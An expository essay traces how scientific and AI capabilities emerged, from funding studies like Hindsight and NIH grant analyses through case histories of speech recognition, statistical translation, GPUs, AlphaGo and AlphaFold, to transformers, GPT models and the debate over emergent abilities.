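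Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight mostly covered the previous 20 years. TRACES went back much further and found that non-mission research was most common between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, so Hindsight would have missed most of it. Suppose a device of 1965 depended on four discoveries in pure chemistry from the 1930s and six pieces of engineering from the 1950s. A study covering the previous 20 years would find only the engineering, while one covering 50 years would find all ten events and credit pure research with 40% of them. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that the weapons in Hindsight relied on older science such as mechanics and electromagnetism.

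The two studies also chose different kinds of success. A new missile usually improves on an old one, and its engineers know what they want. The electron microscope had no close predecessor, and it depended on discoveries about electrons that physicists had made before anyone thought of such an instrument. Each study reached an answer that suited its sponsor. The researchers need not have been dishonest, because the choice of cases and starting date determines much of the result.

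Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, tried to be more systematic. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating diseases of the heart, blood vessels and lungs. The choices included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of many consultants, they picked out 529 articles that had been essential to those advances. In 1976 they reported in *Science* that 41% of the articles had not been clinically oriented. They counted an article as clinical if the scientist had even briefly mentioned an interest in a medical problem.

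That is good evidence that medicine draws on work with other purposes. Surgeons rely on X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered while studying electrical discharges in glass tubes. But the figure of 41% depends heavily on which articles the experts considered essential. Jonathan Grant and colleagues reassessed the study in 2003 and concluded that its method was not reliable enough for others to repeat. Using citation counts to study the care of premature and sick newborn babies, they classed only 2% to 21% of the underlying research as basic, depending on the method. Their figures show that the result can easily change with the choice of method, but because they had changed both the field and the definition, the figures do not show that Comroe and Dripps were wrong by that amount.

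All these studies also started from successes. If 100 aimless projects and 100 directed ones each led to five useful drugs, a historian who began with the ten drugs would credit half of them to aimless research. The historian would reach the same result if those five had taken 10,000 aimless projects. A funder choosing between the two kinds of research also needs to know how many projects of each kind led nowhere.

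The economists Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat later followed more than 365,000 grants made by the US National Institutes of Health from 1980 to 2007, using records that list grants whether or not they led to anything. They reported in 2017 that about 10% of the grants had led directly to a patent, while about 30% had produced an article that a later patent cited. Basic grants were about as likely as applied ones to produce work that a patent cited. This finding fits neither Hindsight nor TRACES very well. The study is probably better evidence than either, although a citation in a patent does not prove that the inventor needed the article.

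In 2019, Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat studied what additional NIH funding achieves. Comparing well-funded diseases with neglected ones would be misleading if the well-funded ones are those where scientists already expect progress, so they relied on chance differences in funding that arise from how the NIH awards grants. Panels of scientists rank applications within a scientific field, but separate institutes, most of them devoted to particular diseases, pay for the grants. An application can therefore win or lose partly because of the other applications its panel saw that season, and some areas get more money by luck. By comparing lucky areas with unlucky ones, they estimated that an extra $10 million led to about 2.7 additional patents by private companies, about half of them for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

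A government that gives $10 million to diabetes research should therefore expect much of the benefit to go to people with other illnesses. But the scientists who won the grants had goals, and so did the companies that used their results. If a company uses an article on diabetes to develop a cancer drug, the drug is a by-product in the sense that it draws on research with a different aim, but the company was still trying to treat cancer.

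## Capabilities that appeared outside the programmes that sought them

Economists can trace patents back to medical grants because the government keeps records of both. Nobody keeps such records for machine intelligence, so people who argue about its origins usually rely on famous cases. The cases are more useful if you ask the same questions about each: who sought the capability, who delivered it, what they called their work, and in which sense, if any, it was a by-product.

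### Speech recognition

In 1969 J. R. Pierce, a director at Bell Laboratories, called for a halt to research on speech recognition. According to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), he described the field as an "artful deceit" and insisted that computers would need a native speaker's knowledge of a language before they could recognise it. Two years later ARPA began funding attempts to give computers that knowledge.

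According to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (National Academies Press), Lawrence Roberts, the ARPA official in charge, wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years. This was a targeted programme, meaning a funded effort whose goal is a capability specified in advance. Green (2026), reviewing Xiaochang Li's book *Divination Engines*, notes that the programme ran under the broad heading of artificial intelligence.

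Most of the teams wrote explicit rules about grammar, meaning and the subject of conversation. In a program built to answer questions about ships, for example, the rules could favour "port" over "pork". Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had settled the details of the tests beforehand, and some ARPA managers thought the programme had failed. The agency did not fund the second phase that Roberts had planned.

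IBM started its speech group in 1972 for a commercial reason. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the company feared computers would soon be powerful enough for everyone, leaving it with nothing new to sell. Someone suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power. Jelinek came for a summer job and ended up in charge of the group, although his expertise was in information theory. Only four of his colleagues knew anything about speech.

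Information theory is the mathematics that Shannon developed for sending messages over unreliable channels, such as a crackling telephone line. Jelinek's group treated the speaker's words as the message and the sound as a garbled version of it. The program searched for the words most likely to have produced that sound. It estimated how likely each word was from the two words before it. After "the prime", "minister" is much more likely than "monster".

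This method needed a lot of text, and in the 1970s very little was available on computers. In *Twenty Years of Bitext* (Brown and Mercer, 2013), Robert Mercer recalls that the group hired typists to copy out children's novels, then switched to patents on lasers because their vocabulary was smaller. The group's best collection was about 100 million words of testimony that IBM had put on computers to defend itself against a US government antitrust suit. By 1984 the group had a system called Tangora, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, that took dictation almost as fast as people spoke. It had to learn each user's voice first, and the user had to pause between words.

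The IBM group built Tangora deliberately, though people sometimes tell the story as one of outsiders stumbling on what AI researchers had failed to find. Speech recognition was the group's stated goal, and Jelinek had promised his managers a working system by 1984. Tangora was a by-product only in its ingredients, which were mathematics developed for telephone lines and documents from a lawsuit.

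The ARPA programme also produced Dragon, a statistical system that James and Janet Baker built as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon. It relied on the probabilities of sounds and words instead of rules about meaning. Jelinek thought it was clearly the best of the ARPA systems. The Bakers then worked at IBM for a few years before starting a company, which released a dictation program for continuous speech in 1997. ARPA, by then called DARPA, resumed its work on speech in 1984 and held annual tests that helped the best methods spread quickly among universities and companies.

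Field labels are a poor guide to the content of this work. According to National Academies Press, engineers who borrowed methods from statistics and information theory often did not think of themselves as AI researchers. A historian who relied on labels might count Dragon as artificial intelligence and Tangora as something else, although the two programs worked in much the same way.

### Translation with the same formula

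Governments had wanted machine translation since the early 1950s, but in 1966 the ALPAC committee, chaired by Pierce, reported little prospect of success. Hutchins (1996) says in *ALPAC* that substantial American funding did not return for about twenty years and that interest in the subject became "something to keep quiet about". Those who carried on mostly wrote dictionaries and grammar rules for their programs.

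The IBM group took up translation around 1987. According to Peter Brown, the computer designer John Cocke learned from a stranger on a plane that the Canadian parliament kept its proceedings on computers in both English and French. Brown, Mercer and their colleagues experimented with the proceedings while Jelinek was on holiday, because he kept them too busy the rest of the year. Jelinek remembers choosing translation with Mercer on walks after lunch, when they also discussed predicting the stock market. In both accounts, the researchers deliberately set out to build a translation program, although IBM had set up the group for another purpose.

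Their method is called the noisy channel. To translate a French sentence *f*, the program pretends that the speaker thought of an English sentence *e*, which came out garbled as French. It then looks for the most likely original:

choose the *e* that maximises P(*e*) × P(*f* given *e*)

P(*e*) is the probability that someone would say the English sentence. P(*f* given *e*) is the probability that a translator given that English sentence would write the French one. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, P(*e* given *f*) = P(*e*) × P(*f* given *e*) / P(*f*). The program can ignore P(*f*) because it is the same for every English candidate.

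Suppose the French sentence is "J'ai faim", which is literally "I have hunger", and the program is considering two translations. The probabilities here are invented:

| English candidate | P(*e*) | P(*f* given *e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am hungry | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.000005 |
| I have hunger | 0.0000002 | 0.9 | 0.00000018 |

The literal version has the higher P(*f* given *e*), because its words match the French ones. But English speakers hardly ever say it, so "I am hungry" comes out about 28 times more probable overall. Dividing the problem this way lets the program learn what good English looks like from any English text, translated or not. Speech recognition uses the same formula, except that *f* is a recording instead of a French sentence.

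The program learned the meanings of words by comparing translated sentences. At first it treated every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It then estimated which words in each pair of sentences translated each other, used these estimates to revise the probabilities, and repeated the process. For example, if "the house" is paired with "la maison" and "the car" with "la voiture", "la" appears with "the" both times. The program gradually links those two words, which leaves "maison" as the likely translation of "house".

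*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) reports that, after training on 40,000 pairs of sentences, the program gave "the" a 61% chance of being translated as "le" and an 18% chance of being translated as "la". It also gave "hear" a 99% chance of being translated as "bravo", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" when French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" This translation was right for parliament but would be wrong in texts that use "hear" in its ordinary sense.

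To test translation itself, the researchers limited the program to 1,000 English words and 1,700 French ones and gave it 73 new sentences. Only four of its translations matched the official ones exactly. Another 18 had the same meaning in different words, and 13 were legitimate translations with a different meaning from the official one, so Brown and colleagues counted 48% as reasonable. More than a third were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available". Even so, correcting all the translations took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the official ones from scratch.

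These were modest results from a small test that the researchers marked themselves. They were impressive mainly because nobody had given the program any French grammar, and because more text and faster computers were likely to improve its performance.

### How linguists and AI researchers reacted

When the group submitted its first results to a conference on computational linguistics in 1988, an anonymous reviewer replied that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that everyone had recognised the statistical approach as a mistake by 1950. Jelinek calls this a rejection, but Brown and Mercer say the conference accepted the paper, and it appeared in the proceedings.

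IBM's speech recognition had provoked less argument. According to Li, as summarised by Green, engineers could treat speech as a problem about sound, so it did not seem strange that they managed without linguistics. Translation was supposed to depend on meaning, and a program that translated without using meaning threatened the basis of linguistics.

The two sides met at a conference in Montreal in 1992, which the media scholar Christine Mitchell describes in *Whether Something Works*. In the title of his talk, Mercer asked whether the rule-based approach was "another cargo cult or just plain snake oil". Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher, compared IBM to the traveller in the folk tale who claims to make soup from a stone and then borrows all the real ingredients. He expected the group to need linguistics in the end. The conference ended with a mock medieval debate in which the speakers had to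 defend the opposing side.

Wilks was partly right. By then IBM was adding tables of French verbs, bilingual dictionaries and rules that rearranged sentences. Jelinek is famous for saying that his speech recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist, but in 1987 he commissioned a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked, because he was sure that grammar would help. Brown said that the group had never opposed linguistics and "just didn't know any".

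Mercer predicted in Montreal that rule-based methods would be obsolete within five years. In US government tests in the mid-1990s, IBM's program did surprisingly well but did not beat Systran, an established commercial rule-based program. Statistical programs did not overtake the commercial ones in official tests until 2003.

Christine Mitchell thinks the choice of test also helped the statistical side. DARPA wanted to measure progress in the algorithms, so it compared translation programs with one another instead of with professional translators. A program could therefore do well with translations that would have embarrassed a professional. This is a good reason to be careful with the scores, but users found the programs valuable too. Brown learned in 2013 that his daughter had been translating Chinese documents with Google's program and then tidying up the results.

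Brown was shocked that the system translated so well, because he had spent the previous twenty years in finance. He and Mercer left IBM in 1993 for Renaissance Technologies, James Simons's hedge fund, and at least eight colleagues eventually followed. Brown's surprise is some evidence against the theory that trading would lead to general machine intelligence, since Renaissance had some of the best people in statistical language research and they had strong reasons to improve their programs. Outsiders cannot see what they built, but Brown says that they lost touch with their old field completely, and he evidently knew of nothing at the fund that translated as well.

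### Backpropagation

Engineers were using the main idea of backpropagation by the early 1960s, long before it became the standard way to train neural networks. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson worked on optimal control, the mathematics of steering something as well as possible. They wanted to know, for instance, how a pilot should fly to reach a given height in the least time. A small change of course in the first minute affects the aircraft's position in every later minute, so testing each change separately would take far too long. Instead, they worked backwards from the end of the flight, calculating how much the result depended on each earlier decision.

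The same calculation works for a neural network. Suppose raising one of its settings by 1 raises a number computed later by 3, and raising that number by 1 raises the final error by 2. Raising the setting by 1 will then raise the error by about 6, so the program should lower it. A network with a million settings would have to run about a million times to test each one separately. Working backwards from the error gives the answer for all of them in about the time a few runs take.

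In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus published a simpler derivation of the engineers' method. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student studying how rounding errors add up over a long calculation, described a general version for computer programs, now known as automatic differentiation. In his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, Paul Werbos applied a similar method to statistical models, including one for political forecasting, and saw that it could also train neural networks.

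Few AI researchers noticed. The method became popular after 1986, when the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Hinton and Ronald Williams, showed that it could teach a network useful ways to represent what it was learning. The three had largely worked out the method for themselves, as had at least two other researchers at about the same time.

Control engineering probably did not give neural networks their most important method, backpropagation, even though engineers discovered it first. If Rumelhart and his colleagues had to reinvent it, the earlier work saved them little time. They might have had it years sooner if they had read about flight paths, which is a good argument for looking at other fields. But the engineers' improvements to flight paths would not have produced a machine that learned to read, because someone who wanted such a machine still had to apply the method to it.

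### Chips for computer games

Graphics processors are a much clearer case of an ingredient that came from another field. A computer game has to calculate the colour of a million or more points on the screen many times a second, using much the same arithmetic for each. Chip makers therefore designed processors that did thousands of simple calculations at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that a computer can do at the same time, although nobody had designed the chips for that.

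By 2007 the chip maker Nvidia offered software that made its processors easier to use for other kinds of work, such as scientific simulation. In 2009 a group at Stanford reported training some networks up to 70 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one. The result that persuaded most researchers came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a competition to recognise objects in photographs. They trained their network for five or six days on two graphics processors made for gamers. The correct answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

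The computer scientist Sara Hooker draws on this history in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* to argue that a research idea often wins because it suits the computers of its time, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks did poorly for decades on ordinary processors, which did one calculation after another, and then succeeded on chips that happened to suit them. Hooker worries that other good ideas are losing now for the same reason. One of her examples is capsule networks, a later idea of Hinton's, which are hard to run efficiently on the chips that made his earlier work famous.

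It is hard to test how often this happens, because nobody knows how well a neglected method would perform on hardware that doesn't exist. But her argument is a reason for caution, because if luck with hardware decided which method won, the success of neural networks is weaker evidence than it seems of which researchers had the right idea.

The chips also show why people who set out to build intelligent machines may depend on other industries. In the 1980s, companies designed computers for AI, including expensive machines for running Lisp programs. General-purpose workstations soon undermined that market, according to National Academies Press. AI computers had too few buyers to pay for rapid improvement, whereas millions of people bought computer games.

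But faster chips were not enough. Krizhevsky and his colleagues also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, which came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built to improve machine vision. People had put the photographs on the web for other reasons, but the labels were made deliberately for ImageNet. The winning program was a by-product in the sense that some of its ingredients had been made for other purposes. The chips' usefulness for neural networks was originally an unintended result of their designers' efforts to make better games.

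### Chess, Go and protein structure

Computer chess was a stated goal for almost fifty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Shannon explained how to program a computer for chess in 1950. Newell and Simon predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to do so. Feng-hsiung Hsu began designing chess chips as a student at Carnegie Mellon in 1985, and IBM hired him and a colleague to complete the work. The final version of Deep Blue had 480 of these chips.

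Deep Blue's builders set out to beat the world chess champion, and they made special hardware because ordinary computers were too slow. Almost nothing about the machine was a by-product of other research. The prediction that a computer would become chess champion was wrong by about thirty years, but the people who succeeded were pursuing the same goal as those who had made the prediction.

Go was harder than chess because a player usually has many more possible moves and it is difficult to tell who is winning halfway through a game. DeepMind chose Go as a test of general learning methods, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it could search far fewer positions.

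DeepMind built AlphaGo partly on work that others had done for different purposes. The program learned first from 30 million positions in games that people had played online for fun, and it ran on graphics processors. It also used a search method from 2006 that relies partly on random samples of possible games, but that method came from programmers who were trying to build better Go programs. In 2017 a new version learned without any human games, and its successor learned chess as well. The deliberate pursuit of Go therefore led to a method that worked beyond Go, although only on games and problems with clear rules.

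Protein structure is the most interesting of these cases because researchers in another field reached the biologists' goal. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Biologists had wanted to predict a protein's shape from its chain since at least the early 1970s. From 1994 they held a contest every two years in which teams predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

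Some researchers tried to solve the problem of protein folding with special computers. In 1999 IBM announced a $100 million project to build a supercomputer for studying it. David Shaw, who had made his fortune from a hedge fund, paid for a machine that simulated the movements of proteins' atoms. It could follow some small proteins as they folded, but it was far too slow to predict the structures of most proteins.

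In 2020 DeepMind entered the protein-structure prediction contest with the second version of AlphaFold, a neural network that had learned from about 170,000 known protein structures. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. A biologist who had spent thirty years simulating atoms would have seen the solution as coming from another field, but DeepMind had chosen the problem deliberately, recruited people who knew about proteins and worked on it for several years. It also depended on biologists for every structure in its training data and for the contest that tested its predictions.

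This is good evidence that someone other than the specialists in a subject may solve its main problem, but much weaker evidence that nobody needs to try to solve it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and Cyc

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers, which would reason by logic, store large amounts of knowledge and talk with their users. One goal was a program that could translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, leaving people to correct the rest. The government spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million.

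The researchers built several computers with many processors working at once, developed a programming language to run on them, and trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists. But they did not produce machines that could converse or translate as the planners had hoped, and few companies wanted the special computers because ordinary ones were improving so quickly. When the project ended in 1992, the government offered its software free to anyone.

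The project had also alarmed American companies. A group of them formed a joint research laboratory in Texas, where Douglas Lenat began work in 1984 on a program called Cyc. He thought earlier programs had failed because they lacked common sense, so he and his colleagues wrote it down for Cyc, one fact or rule at a time. For example, if they entered that swimmers are in water and that people stay wet for a while after leaving water, Cyc could infer that someone who had just finished a swim was probably wet.

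Lenat estimated in 1986 that completing Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. He expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. By 2017 it had more than 24 million rules and facts, which had taken over 1,000 person-years, and people were still adding more. Several companies found uses for Cyc, but it was never able to teach itself as Lenat had hoped. Language models later learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, though they apply it less reliably than a program that follows written rules.

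Fixing their methods early probably does not explain by itself why these programmes failed. The Japanese planners chose logic and special computers at the start, and Lenat kept to handwritten rules for almost forty years. By contrast, Jelinek's group, which had also promised a result, abandoned artificial grammars and changed its sources of text whenever they disappointed. But Hsu settled on special chips and very fast search in 1985, kept to them for twelve years, and won. Keeping to a method probably helps if the method is right, which outsiders usually learn only afterwards.

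### The cases that nobody counts

| Case | Who had the goal | Who delivered it | What they called their work | Kind of by-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | ARPA and IBM | IBM's group and the Bakers | Speech recognition; AI at ARPA | In ingredients |
| Translation | Governments, then IBM's group | IBM's group and its successors | Machine translation | In ingredients |
| Backpropagation | Neural-network researchers | Control engineers, then neural-network researchers | Optimal control; learning | At first in aim, then reinvented on purpose |
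| Fast chips for neural networks | Makers of AI computers | Makers of graphics chips | Computer graphics | At first in aim |
| Chess | Shannon, Newell, Simon and others | IBM | Computer chess | None |
| Go | Go programmers and DeepMind | DeepMind | AI | In ingredients |
| Protein structure | Biologists, then DeepMind | DeepMind | AI | In ingredients |
| Fifth Generation | Japan's government | Nobody in the project | Fifth-generation computers | Goal missed |
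| Cyc | Lenat | Nobody in the project | AI | Goal missed |

Two of the capabilities in the table came from research aimed at something else, and both are components. In every case where a machine became able to do a complete job, such as taking dictation or playing Go, someone had been trying to make it do that job.

Percentages calculated from the table would be misleading, because people remember these cases for having surprised someone. Linguists did not expect a program without grammar rules to translate, and biologists did not expect a games laboratory to win their contest. Successes that went according to plan get less attention. The Canadian program MÉTÉO translated weather forecasts for years without human help, using rules that people had written for that purpose, yet it rarely appears in arguments about where machine intelligence comes from.

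Failures are even harder to count fairly. The Japanese government announced its goals, so everyone could see that it had missed them. But people who wrote airline booking software in the 1980s never promised to solve translation, so nobody lists their work as a failure for not doing so. Targeted programmes that failed are easy to find, while unrelated fields that contributed nothing to machine intelligence are missing from the record. This makes relying on other fields look safer than it is.

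A fairer study would start with lists that people made before they knew the results. A historian could take the capabilities that the Japanese planners wanted in 1981 and find out who first achieved each one and what they had been trying to do. The historian would also need to list the fields that used large computers in 1981, such as weather forecasting, oil exploration and banking, and count how many ever contributed anything.

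## How language models came to do so many things

IBM's researchers translated French into English with a formula, half of which was a language model. It estimated how likely someone was to say a particular English sentence, regardless of the French. Today's most general systems descend from that language model.

### Better guesses about the next word

IBM's program relied on counts of how often three words had appeared together. Counting doesn't work for longer passages, because most sequences of ten words have never appeared before. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* that a full table of probabilities for ten consecutive words, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would need about 10⁵⁰ entries.

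One neural network represented each word as a list of 30 to 100 numbers. During training, words that people use in similar ways got similar lists. A network trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" would therefore also give a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room", because "dog" has a similar list to "cat", and "room" to "bedroom". A model that only counted phrases would learn almost nothing about the second sentence from the first.

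Bengio and colleagues wanted a better statistical model of word sequences, and expected it to help with speech recognition, translation and document search. Bengio later doubted Legg's forecast of general machine intelligence, so he probably didn't expect this work to lead to it soon.

By 2014 researchers were translating with neural networks. One network read an English sentence and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another wrote French from the list. The networks often mistranslated long sentences. In one, a doctor could admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker", but the French version based this on his state of health.

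In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio let the second network look back at the English while it wrote the French. For each new French word, the network gave every English word a weight and drew mostly on those with the highest weights. They called this attention. For example, a network translating "the man" has to look at "man" before it can choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'".

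BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much of its wording also appears in a human translation. Attention raised the network's BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. Moses, a conventional statistical program, still scored higher at 33.3, though the new network was slightly ahead on sentences that contained only words it had learned. The stated purpose of the work was to translate long sentences better.

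### The transformer

Attention began as an addition to networks that read one word at a time. In *Attention Is All You Need*, eight researchers at Google (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the word-by-word reading, kept the attention, and called the result the transformer. It could process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suited graphics processors well.

A transformer turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what the word is looking for, the key describes what it has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. The network combines them like this:

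Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole sentence. QKᵀ gives every pair of words a score for how well the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax then turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1.

In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a trained network might give "it" a weight of 0.7 on "trophy", 0.2 on "suitcase" and 0.1 on everything else. The new description of "it" would then consist mostly of information from "trophy". The network does this several times in parallel and repeats it over several layers. Training sets all the numbers that produce the weights, so nobody has to specify what "it" refers to.

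Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer mainly on translation. It scored 28.4 on English to German, more than 2 points above the previous best, and 41.8 on English to French, although one passage of the paper gives 41.0. Training the larger model took three and a half days on eight graphics processors. The only other task was working out the grammar of English sentences, and the transformer came close to the best specialised programs.

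*Attention Is All You Need* does not mention general intelligence, but it does mention plans to apply the transformer to images, audio and video. The same month, seven of the eight researchers also published *One Model To Learn Them All*, about a single network trained to translate, recognise speech and label photographs. They were evidently interested in generality, but the transformer came out of an effort to improve translation, at a company whose main business was web search.

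### How predicting words can teach arithmetic

A language model learns by trying to predict each word of a text from the words before it. Its mistakes add up to a number called the loss, which training tries to reduce:

L = −(1/N) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)]

Here N is the number of words in the text, and each P is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

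Suppose the text is "Maria had 47 stamps and bought 38 more, so now she has 85". A model might have learned only that such sentences usually end with a two-digit number. If it gives all 90 two-digit numbers the same probability, its loss on "85" is about 4.5. A model that can add might give "85" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Training adjusts the model's settings to reduce the loss, so it will favour changes that help with addition, even if nobody set out to teach the model to add.

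A model could also memorise the sums, since there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. But learning a general method leaves more of its limited capacity for other things and lets it handle sums it has never seen.

Learning to add reduces a language model's average loss very little. If one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum like Maria's, getting all those words nearly right reduces the loss by only 0.00004. A model gains much more at first from learning spelling, grammar and common facts. This is probably one reason early language models were so bad at arithmetic.

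Almost any knowledge can help a program predict text, just as Tyler thought it could help a trader. Predicting text also provides much better feedback than trading, because a language model trained on a chemistry textbook gets a separate correction for every word, while a trading program gets only a profit or a loss.

However, the loss rewards accurate imitation, even when the text being imitated is wrong. If the next sentence comes from someone who believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the best prediction is a false statement.

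### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI published an early example of such a side effect two months before the transformer appeared. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an older kind of network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network summarised the text so far in 4,096 numbers, each held by one unit.

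The researchers then used those numbers to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. They got 91.8% right, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system, and needed far fewer labelled examples. The value of a single unit tracked how positive or negative the reviewer was. On a set of longer reviews, that unit alone was right 92.3% of the time, and all 4,096 units together were right 92.9% of the time. When the researchers fixed this unit at a positive value and had the network write, it produced sentences such as "Best hammock ever!"

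OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes the team as "very surprised" that the network had learned to recognize sentiment. But the same post explains that the researchers were testing whether useful knowledge could appear as a "side effect of language modeling", and that they chose Amazon reviews because they were interested in sentiment. The skill was a by-product, since they hadn't trained the network for it, but they had hoped it would appear. The network was less impressive outside product reviews, and a simple word-counting method did slightly better on reviews of restaurants and other businesses.

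People may also have given the single neuron too much credit. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing the neuron made little difference to how well the other units could sort reviews, and that 100 units chosen at random did better than the neuron alone. This is a good argument against treating one unit as the place where the network stores sentiment. If anything, it strengthens the case that the network had learned about sentiment, since so many of its units carried the information.

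### From translation to general systems

Radford and Sutskever next applied the same kind of training to a transformer. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the model, GPT, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). They trained it to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it briefly on labelled examples of each task they wanted it to do. They wanted a "universal representation" that would work for many language tasks with little adaptation.

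GPT beat the best previous results on 9 of 12 tests. For example, it chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the previous best system. It did worse than an earlier system on one small test of whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 56% against 61.7%.

In 2019 OpenAI dropped the extra training for each task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues described GPT-2, which learned from millions of web pages. They thought that creating a new dataset for every task would become impractical, and they wanted a system that could do many tasks without task-specific datasets. Web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks, such as translation when someone quotes a French proverb and then explains it in English.

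GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems at answering questions about a passage, though those systems had learned from more than 127,000 examples. It translated English to French very poorly, scoring 5 on the test where the transformer had scored about 41, partly because the researchers had tried to exclude non-English pages from its training data.

A team that cared only about translation would probably have dropped GPT-2 after seeing that score. In Lehman and Stanley's terms, the model was a stepping stone that looked like a move backwards. OpenAI's researchers kept going because they judged it by how many things it could do.

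Google's researchers had mostly measured progress in translation, whereas OpenAI's wanted one model for many tasks. OpenAI had made AGI its mission in a charter published two months before GPT. The papers are mostly about language tasks, so someone who read only them could easily miss the larger goal. Individual researchers may also have cared more about the next experiment than about the charter.

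GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion settings, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Tom Brown and his colleagues at OpenAI tested whether it could pick up a task from instructions or a few examples in the text they gave it, without any change to its settings. Arithmetic was one of the tasks:

| Task | Correct with no examples | With one example | With several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
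| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |

The researchers searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, as a child's might. But it did much worse with five digits than with three, and someone who had mastered addition would not, so it seems to have learned an unreliable version of the method.

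These skills became much more useful once OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions. In 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred answers from a small model with this training to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used similar training. Next-word prediction had produced many of ChatGPT's abilities, but OpenAI had worked deliberately to make them available to customers.

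### Whether the abilities appear suddenly

If developers cannot tell what a larger model will be able to do, someone might build general machine intelligence without expecting to. A technical dispute about "emergent abilities" therefore matters in practice. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extending the smaller models' results. For instance, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, but scores rose sharply in larger versions.

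Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If its errors are independent, its score is the accuracy for one digit multiplied by itself five times:

| Accuracy for each digit | Chance that all five are right |
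|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but someone who saw only the right-hand column would think it had suddenly learned to add. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, most of the jumps they examined became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under only two scoring methods. They did not claim that sudden emergence is impossible.

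Later work suggests that they were right about many cases but not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and found that on some tests, even with smoother scoring methods, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, so how much a model had learned from its text mattered more than its size.

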